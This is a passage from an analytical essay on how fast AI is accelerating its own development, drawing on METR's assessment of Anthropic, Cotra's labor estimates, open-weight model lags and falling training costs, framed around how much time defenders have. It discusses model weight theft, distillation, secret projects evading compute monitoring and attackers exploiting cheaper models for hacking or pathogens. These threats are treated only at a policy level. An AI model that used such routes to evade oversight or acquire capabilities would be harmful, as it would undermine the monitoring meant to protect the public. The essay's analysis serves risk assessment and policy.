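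The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied the assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so the public benchmark evidence alone does not establish a doubling.

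The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, in which case comparisons with other companies would understate Anthropic's progress. Under either explanation, 1.4 does not measure how fast AI research is speeding up at the other companies.

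A slow period before late 2025 could also have exaggerated the change. But scores from newer unreleased models made a lasting change in pace look more likely than a single jump. This is evidence for continuity, because a lucky discovery would have produced a jump followed by a return to the old trend.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that AI had led them to try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the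 biggest cause of the acceleration. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters more for a distributed exit than the exact size of the current speed-up, because it bears on whether the speed-up will grow. Outsiders can't easily check it, since Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

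Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measurements and details of forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted this information because it could help other AI developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to verify.

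Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment more than usual. METR took no payment and kept control of its methods and conclusions, which counts in its favor. It also disclosed that a team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

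### From a doubled pace to tenfold research labor

If experiments limit progress, doubling its pace takes much more than doubling the work of researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) tried to infer from METR's result how much extra labor AI must be supplying. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

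Models improve because developers use more computing power and discover better algorithms. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, so better algorithms had to provide the whole acceleration. To double the overall rate of progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast if they had formerly contributed half of it, or two and a half times as fast if they had contributed two thirds. Cotra used a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about AI's share of the credit.

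She then assumed that labor and experimental computing power have equal weights, as in the square-root example above. To find new algorithms two to three times as fast, researchers need four to nine times as much labor, the square of the speedup. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to provide more and more help to keep up the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' labor by around ten. She compares this to every researcher experiencing ten days for each day that passes outside.

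The result is sensitive to the weight given to labor. To find algorithms 2.5 times as fast, the company needs about four times the labor if labor has a weight of two thirds, but about sixteen times if the weight is one third. Under a strict bottleneck, no amount of labor would be enough, so either the bottleneck is looser than that or something besides labor helped. METR's finding about compute does not entirely rule out the second possibility, because it concerned compute used for training, not for experiments.

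In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees gave a similar number, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 trial, open-source programmers thought AI had sped them up by about 20 percent when it had slowed them down by about as much. AI tools have improved enormously since then, but the trial is a reason not to treat the employees' twelve as confirmation of Cotra's ten.

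Thomas Kwa, also of METR, had earlier used the amount of code written at Anthropic to examine a different bottleneck, the time researchers spend on work other than programming. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of code required a fixed amount of thinking and discussion. Even instantaneous coding would then only double the time available for thinking and discussion, so researchers would have use for only twice as much code. An eightfold increase doesn't fit such a strict bottleneck.

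With equal Cobb-Douglas weights for coding and other work, eight times the code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of eight). The estimate barely changes when Kwa varies how easily the two kinds of work can replace each other, because he starts from the amount of code people produced. If replacement is difficult, only an enormous speed-up in coding can explain the eightfold increase. If it is easy, a smaller speed-up is enough, but each additional piece of code is worth more.

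Kwa's argument depends on new code being as valuable as old code. If AI writes 1.5 times as many lines for the same purpose, and half the remaining code is barely useful, the real increase in code is 2.7 times and productivity rises only about 1.6 times. Kwa considered such problems plausible, and his central estimate was that coding agents alone raise productivity about 2.5 times. Other people at METR disagreed with his conclusions. His figure is far below Cotra's, but it covers an earlier period and leaves out help with tasks other than code. Both figures are compatible with a large acceleration that still needs people.

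Forecasters had expected less than METR found. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from early 2026, estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by around 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's result and thought that people who were should change how they forecast.

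### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it sees or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, plausibly because AI is automating the research. METR used a slightly different baseline, an average over nineteen months that may have included a slow period, so progress at twice METR's baseline may not be twice Anthropic's.

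In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the company's models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. But METR found the evidence inadequate, partly because it relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research would accelerate substantially before AI could do it alone. By November, METR's own assessment indicated that such an acceleration was under way.

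In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but still called an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

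In early November, Anthropic warned investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. On November 10, it stated in a securities filing that it had met it. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on its observations of current ones. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company had stated, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold in documentation dated November 9. The two statements can both be true because the documentation concerned a single model and the filing concerned the direction of the company's research.

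The filing is strong evidence that Anthropic's management expects at least a doubled pace. It is weaker evidence that the doubling had already happened, and no evidence on whether the pace will double again. Investors might welcome the announcement, but Anthropic also attached a safety threshold to it, so not all of the company's incentives favor exaggeration.

### Reasons to expect a slower takeoff

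METR measured improvement on tasks with clear instructions and easily checked results, where AI systems have advanced especially quickly. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that in March 2026, AI had even odds of completing easily checked software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. It estimated 90 percent reliability only for much shorter tasks. Research also involves choosing problems, noticing misleading results and deciding when to give up. In an essay on AI's role in its own development, Anthropic reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remained far behind them at choosing goals.

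Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimizing AI research benchmarks, from broad ones that matter throughout the economy. AI could become very good at improving its own algorithms while its ability to run a hospital or plan a military campaign improved much more slowly. Such a takeoff would be less alarming than one might expect from the benchmark scores. It would still carry risk, because software engineering is close to the narrow capabilities and includes most of the skills needed for hacking.

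Diminishing returns are another reason for doubt. In the earlier example with a direct term of 0.4, if progress is proportional to research effort, each doubling of efficiency requires about 52 percent more effort to keep the growth rate constant. Effort therefore has to grow by about 52 percent a year to sustain one doubling a year, and by about 130 percent to sustain two. A company cannot easily hire that fast, so most of the growth would have to come from more or better AI systems doing research. If those systems stop becoming more useful, the faster pace will fade even though AI is still doing a great deal of work.

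Physical constraints could also limit takeoff. Past progress in algorithms has depended on more and more computing power, and building more takes electricity, capital and factories. Even if AI could design a better chip overnight, people and machines would still have to make it. Governments might also restrict the research or its uses, and institutions often take years to adopt technology that already works. These delays also slow many defenses.

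Before the 2026 data, experts disagreed even about the general picture. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a workshop that the Georgetown University research center held in July 2025, where some participants expected automated research to bring rapid acceleration and others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* attributed much of the progress in 2025 to competition between companies and called AI development a very human problem. METR's findings make it hard to argue that AI has only a minor effect on the pace of progress, but they are still compatible with the view that human judgment will limit the acceleration.

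### How much time defenders have

How the speed-up changes from here matters more for defenders than whether it is currently 1.5x or 2.5x. The table starts from METR's central estimate and shows, for three invented scenarios, how many years of progress at the old pace would fit into each of the next three years.

| What happens to the pace | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
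| It returns to the old rate after one year | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| It stays at twice the old rate | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| It doubles again every year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 |

All three rates of progress could be continuous. During a hospital system's three-year security program, AI would advance as much as it used to in four, six or fourteen years, depending on the rate. The program might need only small revisions if AI made four years' worth of progress, but with fourteen, its designers would probably have planned for the wrong attacks.

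The first future would require a bottleneck to appear soon, and METR did not expect one within the next year. The second requires AI's help to grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. The third requires the feedback loop to become considerably stronger than Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September. Cotra takes that possibility seriously and calculates that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year. In May, before METR's assessment, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a more than 60 percent chance of AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028, meaning a system that could plausibly build its own successor (*Automating AI Research*, 2026). Such a system would remove human labor as a bottleneck, but experiments could still limit the pace.

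Better measurement would help to tell these futures apart, but the measurements are getting worse. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated: models score so close to the maximum that further improvement hardly shows. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure even in public models. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish figures including the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the share of technical advances that AI produces. With such data, defenders could see whether the loop was strengthening before the effects appeared in a released model.

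For now, a plan that needs ten more years of gradual progress has little support, but one that can work within two or three years remains possible. Under the lead-ratio formula, if the time capability takes to double is halved, the lag a rival can have without falling too far behind is also halved.

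## Whether other developers stay close to the leader

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best released models on one index, and most other measures showed a larger gap. Rivals stay close only while know-how keeps reaching them and they have the chips to use it.

### How rivals catch up

Published research is the cheapest source of know-how. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of published training recipes and public data sets, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model design by a factor of 3.7. Any competent team could have had those gains almost for free. But the experiment used at most 10^19 operations per model, about a ten-millionth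 of a large commercial training run, and some improvements work differently at full size.

Employees who change jobs bring unpublished knowledge to their new employers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, for example. Even without taking any documents, a researcher who knows which of twenty plausible ideas worked can save a new employer months of experiments. Less knowledge may spread this way as AI does more of the research, because AI systems do not move between companies.

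A developer can also use distillation, which means sending a rival's model many questions and training its own model to give similar answers. This skips much of the trial and error, but it requires access to the rival's model, and the rival can close suspicious accounts or hide the model's reasoning. A developer that relies on distillation will therefore usually lag behind the release of the model it copies.

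Theft has no such limit. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up one or two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive, so a thief with enough chips could match the leader overnight. The thief would then start to fall behind again, since the weights do not show how to build the next model. Public measurements would probably not show either change, because a government that had stolen a model would have no reason to publish its scores.

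Open release gives everyone the same model legally and at once, but it leaves out part of the know-how behind it. None of the sixteen notable open releases counted in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included a full account of the training data. This is a large omission if Patel and Han are right that data matters more than model design.

Finally, rivals may discover the same things independently. The best recent evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Anthropic's loss followed a similar path, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a report from the Chinese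 technology outlet Machine Heart. It stayed at 0.279 across three models from June 2024 to February 2025, then dropped to 0.250 by April 2026 and 0.225 in November. The companies measure loss on different data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Both companies may have found the same improvements, or some may have leaked from one to the other, but in either case neither left the other behind.

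### What holds rivals back

Companies guard their methods closely, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show. Even a single number can help a rival learn that a result is possible and roughly what it costs. When OpenAI published its loss curve in November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). OpenAI and Anthropic have both since published such data anyway, because they want common limits on how fast the frontier moves.

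Restricted release also slows followers. Anthropic had Mythos Preview by April 2026 but did not make Fable 5, a model with the same pretraining loss, generally available until June. For those two months, most rivals could not train on Mythos Preview's outputs or study its behavior.

Money is another obstacle because it tends to go to whoever is already ahead. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* argues that companies may gain a clear technical advantage by training their models continuously on user feedback. A developer that gives its weights away gets much less of that feedback and earns less to spend on the next model.

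The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has revised the rules several times and Chinese companies can rent some computing power abroad. The controls are meant to slow Chinese developers even when they have the know-how. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates that Kimi K2.5, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. Its more speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is eleven times higher. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored only about two points lower than GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

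Ordinary progress explains only part of this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, or by a factor of about 2.3 over the five and a half months between the two releases. Moonshot may have made up the rest with better methods, distillation or training aimed at the benchmarks, or the compute estimates may be wrong. In any case, a large disadvantage in training compute did not leave the company years behind.

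### How far open-weight models trail

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since any publicly available proprietary model first matched or beat its score on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.

On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, which put it 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in late October, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Raschka gives no figure for Large 4, but since no open-weight model scored above Kimi, it must have been at least 93 days behind on this scale.

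Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. If a new best open-weight model came out every 90 days, each 64 days behind at release, the average lag would be 64 + 45 = 109 days. Measuring lag only at release therefore understates the average lag.

Epoch AI publishes comparisons for particular skills as well as its general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared scores on hacking and other cybersecurity tests. Mozilla used METR's measurements of the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a person. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

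| Measure | Period or publication date | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | December 3, 2026 | 3 months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 6 for Ergo |
| General index (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
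| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | undated | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | undated | 8–10 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks is probably the most important one. A developer can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or because the questions were in its training data, but can't easily do this with a private one. The longer lags on private benchmarks may therefore be a better guide to how a model copes with unfamiliar work, such as defending a network against a new kind of attack.

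The size of the gap also depends on the skill measured, because followers concentrate on the skills customers want and can be much further behind on others. Saturated tests hide gaps, so SemiAnalysis used different benchmarks for each era when it compared old and new models.

Mozilla's figures are a doubtful basis for predicting when open models will catch up with closed ones, because the other measures show no steady convergence. Mozilla estimates that the task length models can handle doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. Open models lag by 4.4 months, so closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and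 its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*.

### The gap among the leading companies

A distributed exit depends more directly on the gap between the companies at the frontier, since they are best placed to stop a leader. Raschka's method can also measure this gap using Epoch AI's public scores, which run to May 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came out 56 days after Google's higher-scoring Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta's Muse Spark came out 62 days after Anthropic and OpenAI had both released higher-scoring models. Kimi K2.6, the strongest open-weight model in the data, was 153 days behind by the same method.

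The differences between the American companies may be even smaller than these gaps suggest. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest score, 159.4, and Muse Spark scored 155.1, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the order could be wrong. Kokotajlo said he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier throughout the takeoff. Judging by released models, four were that close, but these data cover only a few months of the takeoff.

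The results were similar in November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on Anthropic's version of the index, which uses a different scale from Epoch AI's public one. Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 177.4 in September. 机器之心 explains that the comparison favors Anthropic because the company tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones.

### Why unreleased models hide part of the gap

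Raschka starts counting on the day a proprietary model becomes publicly available, but its developer had the model earlier. The leader therefore first reached a given score at least as long ago as the public record suggests. If leaders typically hold a model back for two months, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by about five months on December 3 instead of three.

Anthropic's internal models are plausibly about two months ahead of its released ones. The company has disclosed scores for three internal models: 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. Fable 5.2, the best model it had released by December, scored 179.4, which is lower than the September model. The November model's 6.9-point lead over Fable 5.2 equals about two months of progress at the pace of the internal models, or three and a half at the slower pace of the released ones.

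OpenAI also had a stronger model in reserve, with a loss of 0.732 compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss has been falling by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, so the difference represents a little over two months of progress. This conversion is rough because loss doesn't measure what a model learns in later training, but the result is close to the lower estimate for Anthropic.

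These figures set a minimum for how far public models lag behind the frontier, but not for the gap between two companies, because the follower may have unreleased models too. If Anthropic and OpenAI are each about two months ahead of their own products, the gap between their private models could be about the same as the gap between their public ones. Nobody outside can check whether Moonshot or Google is similarly ahead of its own products. Outsiders would learn least about the gap if the leader stopped releasing its best models and used them only for its own research, which is also the most dangerous case.

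### What Kaplan's figures imply

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own loss curve and argued against relying on loss alone to limit AI development. He also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and he thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 operations.

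About 30,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 percent of that speed, would complete 10^26 operations in three months. That would be expensive, but a large technology company or a determined government could afford it.

The disclosure covers only "most" Claude models, so the largest ones may have used more than 10^26 operations, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). He guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. If so, a rival with those methods would still need about 10^26 operations to match it. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so other companies may need more.

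A lead that comes from know-how can shrink faster than one that comes from chips. A developer's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Suppose the leader's methods are four times as efficient as a rival's and it uses three times as much computing power, giving it 12 times the rival's effective compute. If the leader's methods leak to the rival, that advantage immediately falls to three times. If the rival instead acquires as many chips as the leader, the advantage falls to four times, but buying the chips may take years.

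A lead in know-how is therefore easier to lose suddenly. At Ho and colleagues' rate of sixfold improvement a year, a rival whose methods are four months old needs about 1.8 times the leader's training compute to match its model. If algorithms improved twice as fast, with two sixfold gains a year, the rival would need 3.3 times the leader's compute. A follower with enough chips could still manage this, but one with fewer chips than the leader would need the leader's methods.

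Rivals can catch up without matching the leader's data centers, which helps a distributed exit in one respect. It also makes a securing actor's job harder. backslashN worries that proposed treaties depend on monitoring large computing clusters, and that a secret project might soon need less computing power than the monitors are watching for. The same fact could make a leader far more secretive, though, since a few well-informed defectors could erase most of its lead.

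### Why chips still matter

Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research. The final training run is only a small part of what a company does with its chips. The company also uses them to run experiments, generate training data and, increasingly, run the AI systems that do the research.

Know-how does not always transfer from large developers to small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A small developer that stole the technique would gain little from it. It would also have been unlikely to discover the technique itself, because its own experiments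 would have shown only a slight benefit.

Research compute may also explain much of the recent acceleration. METR credited AI with about 80 percent of it at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&amp;D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments, and that allowing for this lowers AI's share to below half. He uses a formula in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

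(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

A follower with as many human researchers as the leader but a quarter of the chips progresses at 0.25^0.45, or about 54 percent, of the leader's pace. If AI systems do all the labor and run on the same limited stock of chips, the follower also has only a quarter of the labor, and its pace drops to 25 percent. Replacing people with AI therefore makes a shortage of chips slow a follower much more, even if its AI is just as good as the leader's. Copying what the leader has already discovered could make up some of the difference.

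Few developers have chips on the leaders' scale. Interconnects counts only four substantial providers of closed models, but a crowded field of open-weight developers. Companies seldom reveal how many chips they have in total or how they use them, although Anthropic has begun to publish a snapshot of its own allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute range from 4.4 × 10^24 operations for GLM-4.7, a Chinese open-weight model of late 2025, to a speculative 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, more than a hundred times as much. Export controls may therefore have mattered little when the task was to train one good model, and may matter much more when it is to run a hundred thousand AIs as researchers.

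### Will the leader pull away?

The main evidence that rivals will stay within months of the leader is their record so far. The open-weight releases that Raschka singles out, from Llama 3.1 in 2024 to Ergo in December 2026, were between 64 and 175 days behind the frontier when they appeared. This lag shows no clear upward trend, even though the frontier sped up in 2026. Followers can use the leaders' released models in their own research, so they share in the acceleration after a delay. Leaders may also decide to slow down. In late November, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*), which is almost half of Kimi's lag.

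But even with a constant lag, followers fall further behind in capability when progress accelerates. If the closed models' doubling time in Mozilla's figures were halved and the lag stayed the same, closed models could handle tasks 3 times as long as open models can, up from 1.74 times. The main channels for shortening the lag are also narrowing. The leaders do their research with models that nobody else can use, and AI does a growing share of it, so fewer people know the details and could take them elsewhere.

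The evidence that developers can stay close to the leader is stronger for the largest companies than for everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI improved their pretraining at about the same time, and each had an unreleased model a few months ahead of its products. In late 2026, neither looked close to pulling far ahead of the other. Developers with a small fraction of those companies' chips have kept up so far by copying and by training efficiently, but mostly while people still did much of the research. If AI takes over that work, the group near the frontier could shrink to a handful of companies, and the others would depend on what those companies choose to release.

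## How long defenders have before a dangerous capability becomes cheap

Building the best AI in the world costs more every year, while matching last year's best AI costs less. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner bases a strategy against misuse on this difference. To follow progress towards superintelligence, a government has to watch the frontier, where only a few companies with enormous data centers can compete. But to keep terrorists from engineering smallpox, it has to worry about a fixed capability, which stays just as dangerous when better models appear and which more people can afford each year.

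*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the cost of training a program to classify the pictures in a standard test with 93 percent accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Better chips and algorithms lower the price of a given level of performance, but they also let the biggest spenders get better performance from the same budget. Those spenders therefore tend to reach dangerous capabilities first, and everyone else follows. The paper calls the time in between a critical period.

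### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls this period the adaptation buffer. It starts when experts can clearly forecast what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when that capability becomes widely available. She thought the buffer had already started for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help.

The buffer can start before any dangerous model exists. If testers foresee a capability six months before the first model has it, and an open-weight model matches that model nine months later, defenders have fifteen months.

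Defenders can get more time if a dangerous capability is forecast earlier or becomes available later. Companies improve forecasts by running trials that measure how much their models would help someone make a bioweapon. They delay availability by keeping new models private for a while, which Toner supports. Three extra months help a defender equally either way, but an earlier forecast doesn't deprive anyone of a useful model.

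### How fast the cost falls

If the cost of a given capability falls sixfold a year, in line with Ho and colleagues' estimate for training compute in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a capability that costs $100 million today will cost $100 million divided by 6^t after t years. It reaches $1 million when 6^t = 100, so

t = ln 100 / ln 6 ≈ 2.6 years.

If algorithms improve twice as fast, two years of progress fit into one, so the cost falls by a factor of 6 × 6 = 36 a year and reaches $1 million after 1.3 years. Cotra's range for Anthropic's algorithms is two to three times the old pace, which would make the wait between ten and fifteen months. But that pace applies only to people who know Anthropic's methods.

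The sixfold figure is very uncertain because Ho and colleagues had to estimate how much capability a model gains from extra training compute, and they had suitable data on only three families of models. Depending on the family, the yearly fall could be anywhere from nothing to fiftyfold. When they looked at the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to ninefold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists an older, slower estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites estimates of up to sixtyfold a year.

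| Yearly fall in training compute | Time for a hundredfold fall | Time if the pace doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times (models from 2012 to 2023) | 4.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues' central estimate) | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 9 times (their estimate for the most efficient models) | 2.1 years | 1.0 year |
| 60 times (the highest estimate Barnett cites) | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |

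The calculation leaves out falling chip prices. Chips get cheaper by a factor of about 1.3 a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and including this decline shortens the wait from 2.6 years to 2.2. Ho and colleagues also excluded distilled models, so a developer that copies from a stronger model may need much less computing power than they estimate. On the other hand, the calculation also leaves out a newcomer's spending on staff and failed attempts, and a newcomer may not know the best methods.

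How cheap a capability must become before an attacker can use it depends on the attacker's budget. A wealthy criminal group might be able to spend $1 million. Many individuals could pay $10,000, but the cost would take 5.1 years to reach that level if it fell sixfold each year.

The largest omission is that attackers do not have to train a model if someone else publishes a suitable one. The UK's AI Security Institute (2026) tested hacking ability on three simulated networks and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June. The gap was five months, far less than 2.6 years. The cost calculation is therefore more useful for estimating how long a capability might stay expensive if every developer kept its weights private and nobody stole them.

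Running a published model also costs money. For an earlier model, Kimi K3, Moonshot recommended at least 64 AI chips, more than a small hospital or a lone attacker is likely to own. But this cost is falling too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms alone cut the price of using a model of a given capability by a factor of three each year.

### How long defenders take

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI is a "normal technology", expect it to change the economy slowly because companies have to build products around a new model, reorganize their work and satisfy regulators. But in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that an attacker can skip this process. A criminal can try a new model the evening it comes out, while a hospital first has to find the money, check that patient records will stay private and train its staff.

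Scott Alexander gives rough numbers for slow adoption in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. Once AI could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, he gives even odds that it will be doing half of those jobs within ten years, partly because personal computers took about twenty years to spread. But he also gives even odds that AI will be obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields within four years. In most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI therefore arrives before human-level AI has finished spreading.

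Alexander also explains that adoption could speed up because a sufficiently capable AI could do the installation and maintenance work that companies now need specialists to do when they buy a computer system. Regulation could still slow adoption.

Ten years is probably too pessimistic for defense, since a power company can use AI to look for flaws in its software long before AI does half its office work. But the company still has to fix the flaws it finds. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that newer models have found vulnerabilities faster and in greater numbers since April 2026, and that organizations have not sped up their repairs to match.

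Developers can give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos from the public and shared it with selected defenders through Project Glasswing. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, suggests that if other companies do the same, a six-month lag in open-weight models could become a useful window for defenders. It also asks who counts as a defender. This matters because organizations that aren't selected, such as a small hospital, get no head start.

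Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models what such a window has to achieve. Defenders must finish deploying their protection before the public release, and also before attackers find a substitute by theft, copying or some other route. Commey treats both times as random, with the chance of finishing in the next week always the same, however long the search or deployment has already taken. If defenders deploy at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ, and the window lasts τ years, the defenders' chance of getting there first is

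μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

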